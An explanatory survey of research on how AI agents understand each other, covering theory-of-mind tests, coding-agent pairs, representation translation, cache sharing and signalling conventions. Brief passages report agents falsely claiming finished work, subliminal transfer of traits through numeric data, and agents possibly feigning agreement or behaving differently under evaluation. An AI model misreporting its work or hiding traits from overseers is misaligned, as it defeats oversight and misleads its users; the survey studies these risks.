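| Bob | Games won | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 16.7% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 5.2 |
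| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 3.0 |

Ten games are a small sample, and the human Alice had been giving hints to a human Bob whose responses she could see. A model that took Bob's place could not influence her later hints. When language models played both Alice and Bob, Lupu and colleagues found that pairs of the same model did no better than mixed pairs.

They also tested whether models could take Eve's point of view by asking each model, after it had given its hints as Alice, what Eve would guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would find the right code, but she did so about 52% of the time. Some predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints and 24 possible codes. The result was the same when the prompt emphasised that Eve didn't know the keywords. As in the Google study, models acted as if another player had information that only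 the models had.

Lupu and colleagues see a second failure here, because Alice should give different hints if she expects Eve to work out the code. But the model was asked to predict Eve's guess only after it had chosen the hints, so it may not have considered her guess when choosing them. Either way, its choice of hints is inconsistent with its later prediction.

In a further test, Eve had to guess the keywords and then, in a separate prompt that revealed them, say what she would have guessed without knowing them. Most models recognised that they wouldn't have known the answer, but none reproduced its earlier guess more than 10% of the time. The models couldn't see their earlier guesses, so the task was closer to the self-prediction experiments than to remembering a belief. The tests covered models up to Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1, which are now well out of date.

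### Coding agents that ignore each other's plans

Agents that work on software together can tell each other what they intend to do. This should make theory of mind easier, but they may not take what they are told into account. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same codebase, working in its own copy. It could send messages to its partner but couldn't see its partner's copy. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

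| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

Overall, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. Poor understanding between partners does not explain all of this gap. A lone agent sees all of its own work and never has to merge it, whereas a pair can fail because both agents edited the same lines. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

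Messages made almost no difference to the success rate, which averaged 17.1% with them and 17.6% without. They did reduce conflicts between edits. Agents that began by sending a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But agreeing on where to edit doesn't ensure that the results will work together. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One said that a new option should be off by default, the other later reported it as on, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

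Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner behaved as if that work weren't happening. For example, agent A said it would use a function that B was writing, and B said where its code would go, but A then acted as if B's code wouldn't exist. In another, A warned B not to add A's part of the code to B's copy, but B announced that it would add the whole section, including A's part. B's version of that part was wrong, and it ended up in the final program.

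Broken promises caused another 32% of the failures. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner therefore had a reasonable but false belief about what the agent had done. Communication failures, such as unanswered questions, caused the remaining 26%. These percentages are based on the researchers' interpretation of only 50 cases, and all five models date from 2025.

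Khatua and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty comes from training. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, but an agent in a separate workspace can't check anything its partner says about its code. The paper recommends that agents share evidence, such as the exact lines they have written. *Claim Plane* (July 2026), a design for parallel coding agents, relies less on the agents' understanding of each other. Agents declare which parts of the program they intend to change, and the system determines whether those changes can proceed together. Its main evaluation, on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, was still at the planning stage.

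## Can one neural network interpret another's internal representations?

An agent's behavior can be equally consistent with two very different world models. If another neural network could interpret a recording of the activity inside the agent's network, the recording might show which model the agent has. Several research groups have tried to make this possible.

### The same content in different coordinates

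A neural network represents a word or a document as a vector, a list of numbers that gives the position of a point in space. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers per vector, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the networks behind agents A and B have each learned to represent three kinds of document:

| Document | A's vector | B's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
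| Outline | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Invoice | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

B's points are A's points rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. The rotation keeps every distance the same, so in both networks an outline is closer to a draft than to an invoice. Both networks are equally good at any task that depends on which documents are alike. But if B receives A's raw vector for an invoice, (0, 1), B will treat it as a draft, and nothing will indicate the error.

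In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network from scratch several times to compress images of handwritten digits to two numbers each, which can be plotted as a point. Chance differences between runs, such as the random starting weights, produced different arrangements of points, but the distances between the points stayed roughly the same.

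They solve this by describing each item by its similarity to a few reference items, called anchors. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the draft and the invoice are the anchors, the outline becomes (0.8, 0.6) in both A's and B's networks, because turning the whole space doesn't change any angles.

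Moschella and colleagues tried this on FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that represent English words as vectors. Across about 20,000 words that both systems included, the average similarity between a word's two raw vectors was 0.01. With 300 random words as anchors, the average rose to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other system was usually the same word. However, the two systems shared only about five or six of a typical word's ten nearest neighbours.

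The method needs anchors that both networks can represent, and someone has to know which item in one network matches which in the other. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) treats this matched data as the condition for the whole approach. Two agents that can agree on 300 anchors must already have another way to tell each other what they are referring to.

### How much do different networks agree?

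Anchors help only to the extent that two networks agree on which things are similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that this agreement grows as models improve, and that networks with different training are converging on one statistical model of reality. Part of the argument is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so more general models have fewer ways to differ.

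They tested this across images and text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model represented the pictures and a language model represented the captions. For each picture and its caption, they compared the ten nearest neighbours in the two models:

score = average of (neighbours that both models pick) / 10

Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

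*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measure similarity. Larger models can score higher even if their representations are unrelated, partly because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the points, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

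*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) partly disagrees. The researchers looked at the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and found that models also increasingly agree on which items those links join. So the convergence isn't limited to small neighbourhoods. Exact distances again agreed much less, which limits what simple translators can do. A rotation keeps all distances the same, so it can't exactly convert one network's space into another's if the distances differ.

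A more damaging objection is that the sample was too small. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the image-text score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The two kinds of model have similar broad categories but organise the details differently.

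Koepke and colleagues' results are much more encouraging for two agents that both work with text. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Six language models from different families also ordered the captions within a category very similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But similar geometry doesn't prove that two networks represent the same content, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the similarity may reflect spurious correlations.

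### Letting one network finish another's work

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers run the first layers of network *f*, pass the result through a small connecting layer *h*, and feed it into the later layers of network *g*:

input → f₁ … fₖ → h → gₖ₊₁ … gₘ → output

Researchers train only *h*, the layer that connects the two networks. If the combined network performs well, *h* has apparently translated between them. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which researchers successfully joined a network trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of places. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones. With relative representations, *h* isn't necessary. Researchers have used them to connect the first part of a network trained on English to the last part of one trained on French.

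However, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that represent very different information. They even stitched clusters of random noise into networks trained to recognise images. This probably works because *h* only has to send each cluster to the region that *g* associates with the right label. Ten clusters could stand for ten digits without containing any information about the digits' shapes.

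*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* criticizes the standard test of functional similarity for ignoring invariances, which are changes to an input that don't affect a network's response. Two networks might both label a picture "cow", one based on the animal's shape and the other on the grass, so changing the grass would affect only the second. For the same reason, agent B might learn to act correctly on agent A's activations without representing the situation as A does.

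### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed without anchors or any other matched examples. They worked with embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector, mostly for use in search. Their program, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from one model and a million from another, made from different passages. It learns to translate between them under three constraints:

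- Another network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should be unable to do so.
- A vector that goes into the other model's space and back should end up where it started.
- Two passages should be as similar after translation as before.

For one pair of models, dropping either of the last two constraints, or part of the first, reduced the accuracy from 91% to zero.

To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether it was closer to the correct vector than to any other in a batch of 8,192 (or 800 for tweets). These are the results for models built on different base networks:

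| Texts | Correct vector came first |
|---|---|
| The same kind of text as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| The same kind of text as in training, to or from CLIP, a model also trained on images | 0–72% |

The first row is remarkable because without translation the correct vector almost never came first. Jha and colleagues take their results as evidence of a universal geometry that works across subjects, but the results on medical records don't support this very well. For translations from the model Granite to the model GTE, accuracy fell from 95% on familiar text to 8% on medical records. The average cosine similarity to the correct vector hardly changed, from 0.87 to 0.85, so an agent that looked only at that score wouldn't notice the drop in accuracy. The translated vectors were evidently still in the right region, but no longer precise enough to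 identify a particular record.

An imprecise translation can still reveal information about the original text. Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 50 company emails and tried to reconstruct the text. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed information from as many as 80% of the emails. Someone who stole an agent's database of vectors could therefore learn something about its documents without access to the model that produced the vectors.

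Translating an agent's working state is harder than translating embeddings. An embedding model gives one vector per passage, and its developers train it to put similar passages close together. A language model in the middle of a task has a separate vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, and its training doesn't require these vectors to be easy to compare.

### Asking questions about activations

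A program could describe in English what one network's vectors contain, instead of translating them into another network's vectors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a language model's activations. Developers fine-tune a language model to do this using recorded activations paired with questions and correct answers. For example, the activations might come from agent A while it works on a file, and the question might be "Does this agent consider the file final?"

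Earlier readers were trained for narrow tasks, such as describing what a model believed about its user. *Activation Oracles* trains readers on a wider range of questions and tests them on tasks very different from those in training. Performance on unfamiliar tasks matters because anyone who already has labelled examples of a particular belief could train a probe for it instead.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the reader found it in the activations, because the reader is a language model with its own knowledge and biases. If most of the files in its training examples were final, it could usually be right by always answering yes. It might also detect from the activations only that A is reading a signed contract, then guess that A represents it as final. Language models made a similar mistake when they read transcripts of negotiations and attributed their own priorities to the negotiators.

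An experimenter can check for this by keeping the question the same, substituting activations from a case with a different answer, and seeing whether the reader's answer changes. Cases in which A holds a false belief are especially useful, because a reader relying on general knowledge would then answer incorrectly. Comparing the reader with a second one that sees only A's text would show how much the activations add. Sobotka and colleagues made a similar comparison between their probes and a predictor that used only the prompt.

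### Sending a cache instead of a message

Two agents that run on the same model can share internal representations without a translator. As a language model processes text, it stores two vectors for each token at every layer, a key and a value, in what is called the KV cache. When it produces a token, it uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and retrieves information from their values. If one agent passes its cache to the other, the recipient can continue as though it had processed the first agent's text itself.

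*KVMARK* (2026) reports that LatentMAS, a system of this kind, was consistently more accurate than text-based teams in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming, without extra training. It says the agents must share an architecture so that their caches have the same dimensions. Matching dimensions can't be enough, because A's and B's networks also had the same dimensions in the example of the rotated vectors. *Agent Primitives* (2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring the agents to have the same parameters (the numbers learned in training) and the same way of encoding a token's position. The system also has to renumber the positions when it joins A's cache to B's prompt, or tokens from both could have the same position.

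A model usually needs a trained adapter to use a different model's cache. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) notes that attempts to reuse caches across models without an adapter have repeatedly failed. The models may have different numbers of layers and divide text into different tokens. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) adds that two models' features can be broadly comparable without matching layer by layer, so layer 10 of one may not correspond to layer 10 of the other.

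An early adapter, Cache-to-Cache, translates individual tokens and requires both agents to have the same text, so it is unsuitable for most teamwork, where one agent knows something the other doesn't. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) presents an adapter that sends a summary of the new information instead. In early experiments with agents that had different texts, this adapter was 8.5 times as fast as communication in text and improved two measures of accuracy, by 7.5% and 23%. When the agents shared a text, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than the 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache.

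The speed is easier to explain than the accuracy, because A doesn't have to write a message one token at a time and B doesn't have to process it from the beginning. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which direct exchange matched text but never exceeded it. It also cites an audit by Zhang and Emu (2026), which found that a team's overall accuracy doesn't show how much the exchanged vectors contributed. Agents can therefore seem to communicate when the vectors carry little information. To rule this out, an experimenter could replace A's cache with one from an unrelated task and see whether B does worse.

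### What a sentence leaves out

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that text is the wrong medium for agents. A language model's internal state is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and a message is a short sequence of words. Many different states produce the same message, so the receiver can't recover the original state from it. If A is 70% sure that a file is final, it might write "the file is final", and it might write the same if it is 99% sure. Zhou and colleagues express the loss as

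error = ‖h − f⁻¹(f(h))‖

Here *h* is A's internal state, *f* turns a state into words, and *f*⁻¹ is the receiver's attempt to turn the words back into a state. They argue that these errors accumulate over a conversation until the agents' behaviour diverges.

A message contains less information than the network state behind it, but that loss isn't necessarily harmful. If system A edits a file that system B will send, B needs to know whether it can send the file, not everything A's network computed while editing it. If A's degree of certainty matters, A can state it or B can ask. Errors also don't have to accumulate, because a later message can correct an earlier one.

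The formula has another problem if A and B run on different models. It subtracts one agent's vector from the other's, which makes sense only if both vectors use the same coordinates. In the table of documents, B could understand the word "invoice" perfectly and the formula would still give a large error, because (0, 1) and (−1, 0) are far apart.

Zhou and colleagues also cite agents that said they had finished a task they hadn't done. These agents failed to act or to report honestly, and a richer channel wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

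The main argument for text is that it works between different kinds of systems. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* calls it the only representation that every model agrees on, though the same words can mean different things in different models. Zhou and colleagues accept that text also lets people follow and supervise what agents are doing. People can't read a cache this way, so they would have trouble noticing if someone altered one as it passed between two agents. *KVMARK* proposes a hidden mark that breaks if anyone tampers with the cache. The mark could show that the cache arrived unaltered, but not what it meant.

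### Numbers that carry a preference

Text is sometimes harder to inspect than this suggests. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no references to cats. The student sometimes acquires the obsession anyway, and may exclaim "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

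Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. The trait passes mainly when teacher and student share a base model. This would be expected if the numbers contain slight traces of the teacher's internal state that have the same effect only on a network with nearly the same weights. The traces would have little effect on a student with different coordinates, just as a raw cache is useless to a different model. Someone checking the numbers would find nothing about cats.

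But a shared base model may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of additional ones. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Training on the numbers also changed the weights of the students in these experiments. Receiving such numbers in a message doesn't change an agent's weights, so the results don't show that two copies of a model could pass preferences to each other in ordinary conversation. The risk is clearer for developers who train one model on another's output, since filtering out every mention of a trait may not stop it from spreading.

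## What happens when agents give the same message different meanings?

Agents that write to each other have to connect the same words with the same things, though they don't have to interpret each other's vectors. They do this through conventions, which are arbitrary rules that work only because both sides follow them. The philosopher David Lewis described conventions in 1969 as solutions to coordination problems. The Lewis signalling game shows how two good conventions can clash.

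### Two codes that work equally well

Suppose agent A can see whether a file is final or a draft. Agent B can't, but B has to decide whether to send it to the client. A can communicate with B only by sounding a ping or a buzz, and neither sound means anything yet. Both agents succeed if B sends a final file or holds back a draft.

| | B sends on a ping and waits on a buzz | B sends on a buzz and waits on a ping |
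|---|---|---|
| A pings for a final file and buzzes for a draft | 100% success | 0% success |
| A buzzes for a final file and pings for a draft | 0% success | 100% success |

If the agents hold opposite conventions, B would do better to ignore A and toss a coin. Nothing in the game favours either convention, so A can't work out which one B follows by reasoning alone, however many levels deep.

If a share p of all agents follow the first convention and the rest follow the second, two agents that meet at random succeed with probability

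p² + (1 − p)²

If a population is divided between two meanings for a message, two randomly chosen agents will interpret it the same way 50% of the time when the split is even and 82% of the time when nine out of ten agents agree. A larger vocabulary makes accidental agreement less likely. Five situations and five signals allow 120 one-to-one codes, and two agents that pick codes at random will understand each other 20% of the time on average.

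Complete failure is easy to notice. B can fix it by reversing its code after a few mistakes, as long as A doesn't reverse its own code at the same time. But agents that agree on 95 signals out of 100 will usually succeed, and they may blame the occasional failure on bad luck.

### The same words in a different order

Agents can agree on what every word means and still read a sentence differently. Suppose A and B both write "v2 v3" when one version of a file replaces another. A names the replacement first and means that v2 replaces v3, but B expects the replacement last and concludes that v3 replaces v2. B always reads A's messages as sensible instructions, so neither agent notices an error. B then deletes the version A wanted to keep.

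Programmers know well that the same pair of arguments can mean different things in different interfaces. The Unix command *cp* takes the source first and the destination second, while the C function *memcpy* takes the destination first.

B could expose the mismatch by paraphrasing the message, for example as "I'll delete v2". Repeating "v2 v3" back wouldn't help, because A would read it in its own way and confirm it. A message with only one sensible reading would also expose the mismatch. If A writes "editor typo" to report that an editor fixed a typo, B reads it as saying that a typo fixed an editor, which makes no sense. The mismatch stays hidden only in messages where both readings are plausible.

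### Private codes in Hanabi

AI agents that learn by playing together often invent their own conventions. Researchers study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25.

In self-play, agents train and play with the same partners. They can reach superhuman scores in Hanabi this way, but they easily learn private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card. A partner it hadn't trained with would take the hint as information about colour.

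Researchers can reveal such codes through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes cross-play as a test that is easy to run and shows whether a training method could produce agents that work with people. If two agents trained by the same method can't coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with anyone else.

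A miniature version of Hanabi closely resembles the game of pings and buzzes. One player sees the randomly dealt hand and must signal it to the others through its choice of action. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs of this game from different random starting points. The runs settled on different conventions, and players from runs with different conventions miscoordinated.

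Other-play, the method that the 2020 paper proposes, makes arbitrary codes useless during training. At the start of each game, the training program shuffles the names of the colours for one of the two players. An agent that hints "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card" now has a partner that may see the hint as "green" or "red". With five colours, "blue" remains "blue" in only one game out of five, so the code rarely pays. In effect, the agents maximise

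average over all shuffles φ of score(π, φ(π))

where π is the agent's strategy and φ(π) is the same strategy with the colours renamed.

The program can't shuffle the ranks in the same way, because players have to lay the cards in order and a 1 is not interchangeable with a 5. Agents trained with other-play therefore tend to communicate through ranks. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that they hint the rank of a playable card to mean "play this", and the partner often plays it safely without knowing its colour. The researchers also wanted a test partner that communicated through colours, but found it hard to train one naturally, so they gave the agent an extra reward of 0.25 whenever it hinted a colour.

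Other-play significantly raised cross-play scores in the 2020 experiments, and worked best when combined with an extra training task that encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards. But it doesn't rule out every private code. Agents can still agree that a hint of *any* colour means a particular move, because shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule. If one pair settles on "any colour means play the leftmost card" and another on "any colour means discard it", agents from different pairs will still fail when they play together.

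Off-belief learning, which dates from 2021, starts from literal meaning. An agent at its first level takes a hint of "blue" to mean only that certain cards are blue, and agents at later levels may infer more. Shih and colleagues, also in 2021, kept conventions but isolated them by dividing an agent into one part that handles the task and another that holds a particular partner's conventions. They found that the second part carried over to new tasks.

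Researchers call the general goal zero-shot coordination, meaning success with an unfamiliar partner without practice together. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), they still judge progress by cross-play scores. Tests with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use programs that imitate human players instead. A high cross-play score shows that agents from one training method understand each other. It is much weaker evidence of how they would manage with a partner that already has its own code, which an agent may well meet outside the laboratory.

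### Success without understanding

Cross-play exposes a mismatch because the agents fail. But two agents can also succeed every time while interpreting their signals in opposite ways. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a signalling game between two separate rooms.

The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the receiver in the other room, who then opens or closes a switch. The receiver never sees the light, and the sender never sees the switch. Each colour has one right action, which neither agent knows in advance. Both agents gain a point if the receiver chooses the right action and lose a point otherwise. The agents take turns in the two roles, and each keeps a running total of the points every signal has earned it, by colour when sending and by action when receiving.

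Suppose the right actions are to open the switch for red and close it for green. Two agents might arrive at the following habits:

| What happens | Signal | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sees red | Ping | B opens the switch | Correct |
| A sees green | Buzz | B closes the switch | Correct |
| B sees red | Buzz | A opens the switch | Correct |
| B sees green | Ping | A closes the switch | Correct |

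Agents A and B never make a mistake, even though A sends a ping for red and B sends one for green. If A heard its own ping, it would close the switch, which is the wrong action for red. If A assumes that B responds to a ping as A would, it will wrongly infer that red calls for a closed switch.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran the two-agent version 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, the agents earned the maximum reward, but in 51% of rounds the receiver did not respond to the signal as the sender would have. The two agents' responses always matched in about 40% of the runs and never matched in another 40%. We would expect this split if the agents learn the code from A to B and the code from B to A independently, because the two codes would then agree only by chance.

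Opposite meanings become a problem when a third agent joins. It hears pings from A that mean red and pings from B that mean green, and the agents in this experiment don't keep a separate set of meanings for each partner. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward had recovered only to 0.80 out of 1. The runs in which A and B had shared meanings adapted to the newcomer, but those with opposite meanings mostly did not.

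Groups that had three agents from the start, all of whom played with one another, almost always developed shared meanings. At the end of training, successful misunderstandings made up 2% of rounds, and a fourth agent could join without lasting harm. The reason is clearest in the simple case of two signals:

1. Suppose C opens the switch when it hears a ping. A and B must then both use a ping for red, or one of them would fail with C. So A and B send in the same way.
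2. The same argument with A as the receiver shows that B and C send in the same way, so all three use one code for sending.
3. A responds correctly to B's signals. Since A sends exactly as B does, it would respond correctly to its own signals too.

With only two agents, step 1 is impossible because no receiver hears from both of them. Three agents aren't enough either if some of them never play together. Kondylidis and colleagues tested groups in which two of the three agents could play only with the third. About half of the successes were again misunderstandings, and when all three could later play together, the average reward reached only 0.71. Four agents had the same problem when they were split into two groups and each agent played only with members of the other group.

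The three agents must also meet in every situation that matters, since agents that agree about red and green may still disagree about yellow. Once they have communicated successfully in all of these situations, any other agent that communicates successfully with one of them, as both sender and receiver, can be assumed to share their meanings.

These were simple learning programs, not language models, and the separate rooms are an extreme condition. An agent that knew which action was right for red could notice the inconsistency by comparing how it sends and receives messages. Still, the experiment shows that successful teamwork between two agents doesn't prove that they mean the same thing. Here, the third agent exposes a mismatch that A and B already had, but some contradictions exist only among three or more agents.

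### When "stable" means "fixed"

Language models start with mostly the same vocabulary because they learned it from much the same text. But differences in their instructions, later training or updates can lead them to give the same word different meanings, even if they are two copies of one model.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, illustrates the danger with an invented case. During a large power cut, one agent manages the electrical grid and another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail, though it is still too fragile to carry a full load. The second agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents that they can use electricity as normal. Thousands of people switch on their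 appliances at once, and the substation fails again.

The grid agent's message was true, and the announcement would have been reasonable if "stable" had meant what the second agent thought. The second agent could have asked whether the substation could take a normal load. Reid and colleagues warn that language-model agents may invent the details an ambiguous message leaves out instead of asking.

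Records of real agent teams suggest that such misunderstandings are a small part of what goes wrong, though the evidence covers only certain kinds of team. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 discussions in which a group of language models talked for at least two rounds and still gave a wrong answer. Ninety-eight of them, or about 3%, contained an "interpretation mismatch", in which agents understood the task, the question, a term or the required answer differently. Another category, in which agents treated two different answers as the same, contained 55 discussions. By comparison, agents agreed too early in 59.6% of the discussions.

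Two language models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, did most of the labelling. Three people also labelled each of 200 randomly chosen discussions, and the automatic labels matched the human consensus fairly well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. But a random sample of 200 would contain only about six interpretation mismatches, too few to show how reliable that label is.

Interpretation mismatches were among the easier errors for the agents to correct as they talked, perhaps partly because the labellers could find only mismatches that left a trace in the transcript. If two agents use a word differently and never discover it, the transcript looks like agreement. The agents also had little reason to use words differently, since most were answering the same exam-style question, without the separate professional vocabularies of the grid example.

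Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used seven systems of language-model agents and six expert annotators to develop an earlier classification, MAST. It lists 14 ways for such teams to fail, but has no category for differences in meaning. The closest category is an agent proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. An automatic annotator based on OpenAI's o1 model put 6.8% of the failures it found in 1,642 records of agents at work into this category. Differences in meaning presumably account for a smaller share, since many wrong assumptions have nothing to do with the meaning of a word.

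The agents in the systems studied for MAST also shared a workspace and a common program that coordinated them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information, and finds some kinds of failure that MAST doesn't include. Agents from different companies would probably disagree about what terms mean more often than agents with one designer, but neither the 3% nor the 6.8% measures that.

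### Testing a vocabulary before using it

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents test their words on real cases before relying on them. The idea draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who described an expression's meaning through the situations in which a speaker would agree or refuse to apply it. The agents need to apply each term to the same things, but their internal representations can differ.

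The procedure works like this:

1. Choose a set of events that both agents can observe, such as posts on a website.
2. For each term, ask both agents whether it applies to each event. They can answer yes, no or neutral, and a public record keeps every answer.
3. Count the events on which both agents said yes or no, and how often they contradicted each other.
4. Certify the term if the contradiction rate is low enough, with an allowance for chance, and if the agents both gave definite answers often enough.
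5. Use only certified terms in decisions that require agreement.
6. Repeat the test regularly with new events, and withdraw any term that no longer passes.

Two agents can resume using a withdrawn term if one adopts the other's usage and the pair then passes a new test. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that they should adopt the usage of the agent with more definite answers on record, though they call this step only a sketch.

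A short test could make a term look safer than it is, so step 4 uses a cautious estimate called the Wilson upper bound. If the agents contradict each other on a share p of k comparisons, the estimate is

u = [p + z²/(2k) + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k)

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. A term passes if u is no higher than the chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, it needs at least 52 comparisons if the agents never contradict each other, and 87 if they do so once.

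Schoenegger and colleagues guarantee that if a term passes, the true contradiction rate is below the limit with at least the chosen confidence. This is slightly too strong, because the Wilson formula is an approximation. Two agents that contradict each other on 5% of all events have a 6.9% chance (0.95⁵²) of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction, which is more than the 5% allowed under the guarantee. An exact calculation would require 59 comparisons.

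The guarantee also applies to each term separately. If a decision depends on ten certified terms, each with an independent 5% risk of contradiction, the agents could disagree on at least one term about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated agents with six colour words, and added small random errors to the agents' answers:

| How the agents' meanings compare | Contradictions with all terms | Contradictions with certified terms | Average number of certified terms |
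|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Different for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The paper's largest claimed improvement, a 96% reduction in disagreement, comes from the last row. But in 95 of those 100 runs no term passed, so the agents avoided disagreement because they had no words left to use. That result is still a useful warning not to rely on the vocabulary. In the first row, even agents with identical meanings lost about a third of their words to random errors and limited testing.

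In another simulation, one agent changed its use of a term after certification. Contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6% while the list of certified terms stayed the same. A new test removed the changed term and brought the rate back to about 2%. Renegotiation restored part of the lost vocabulary.

The only test on language models was small. Schoenegger and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to moderate online content by different standards, then tested the terms "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. With those two terms, contradictions on 50 new events fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the lower figure is at most two or three contradictions. Limiting the moderators to these two terms also prevents them from telling each other that a post is spam.

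The procedure certifies only single words, so two agents could pass it for both "high" and "risk" but still disagree about which cases are "high-risk". It would also miss the disagreement between the agents that read "v2 v3" in opposite ways, since they agree about what each name refers to.

It also covers only two agents at a time and assumes that they answer honestly. An agent could feign agreement during the test and use the term differently afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues think current systems probably can't sustain such deception, but they don't test this, and they list different behaviour under evaluation as one possible cause of diverging meanings.

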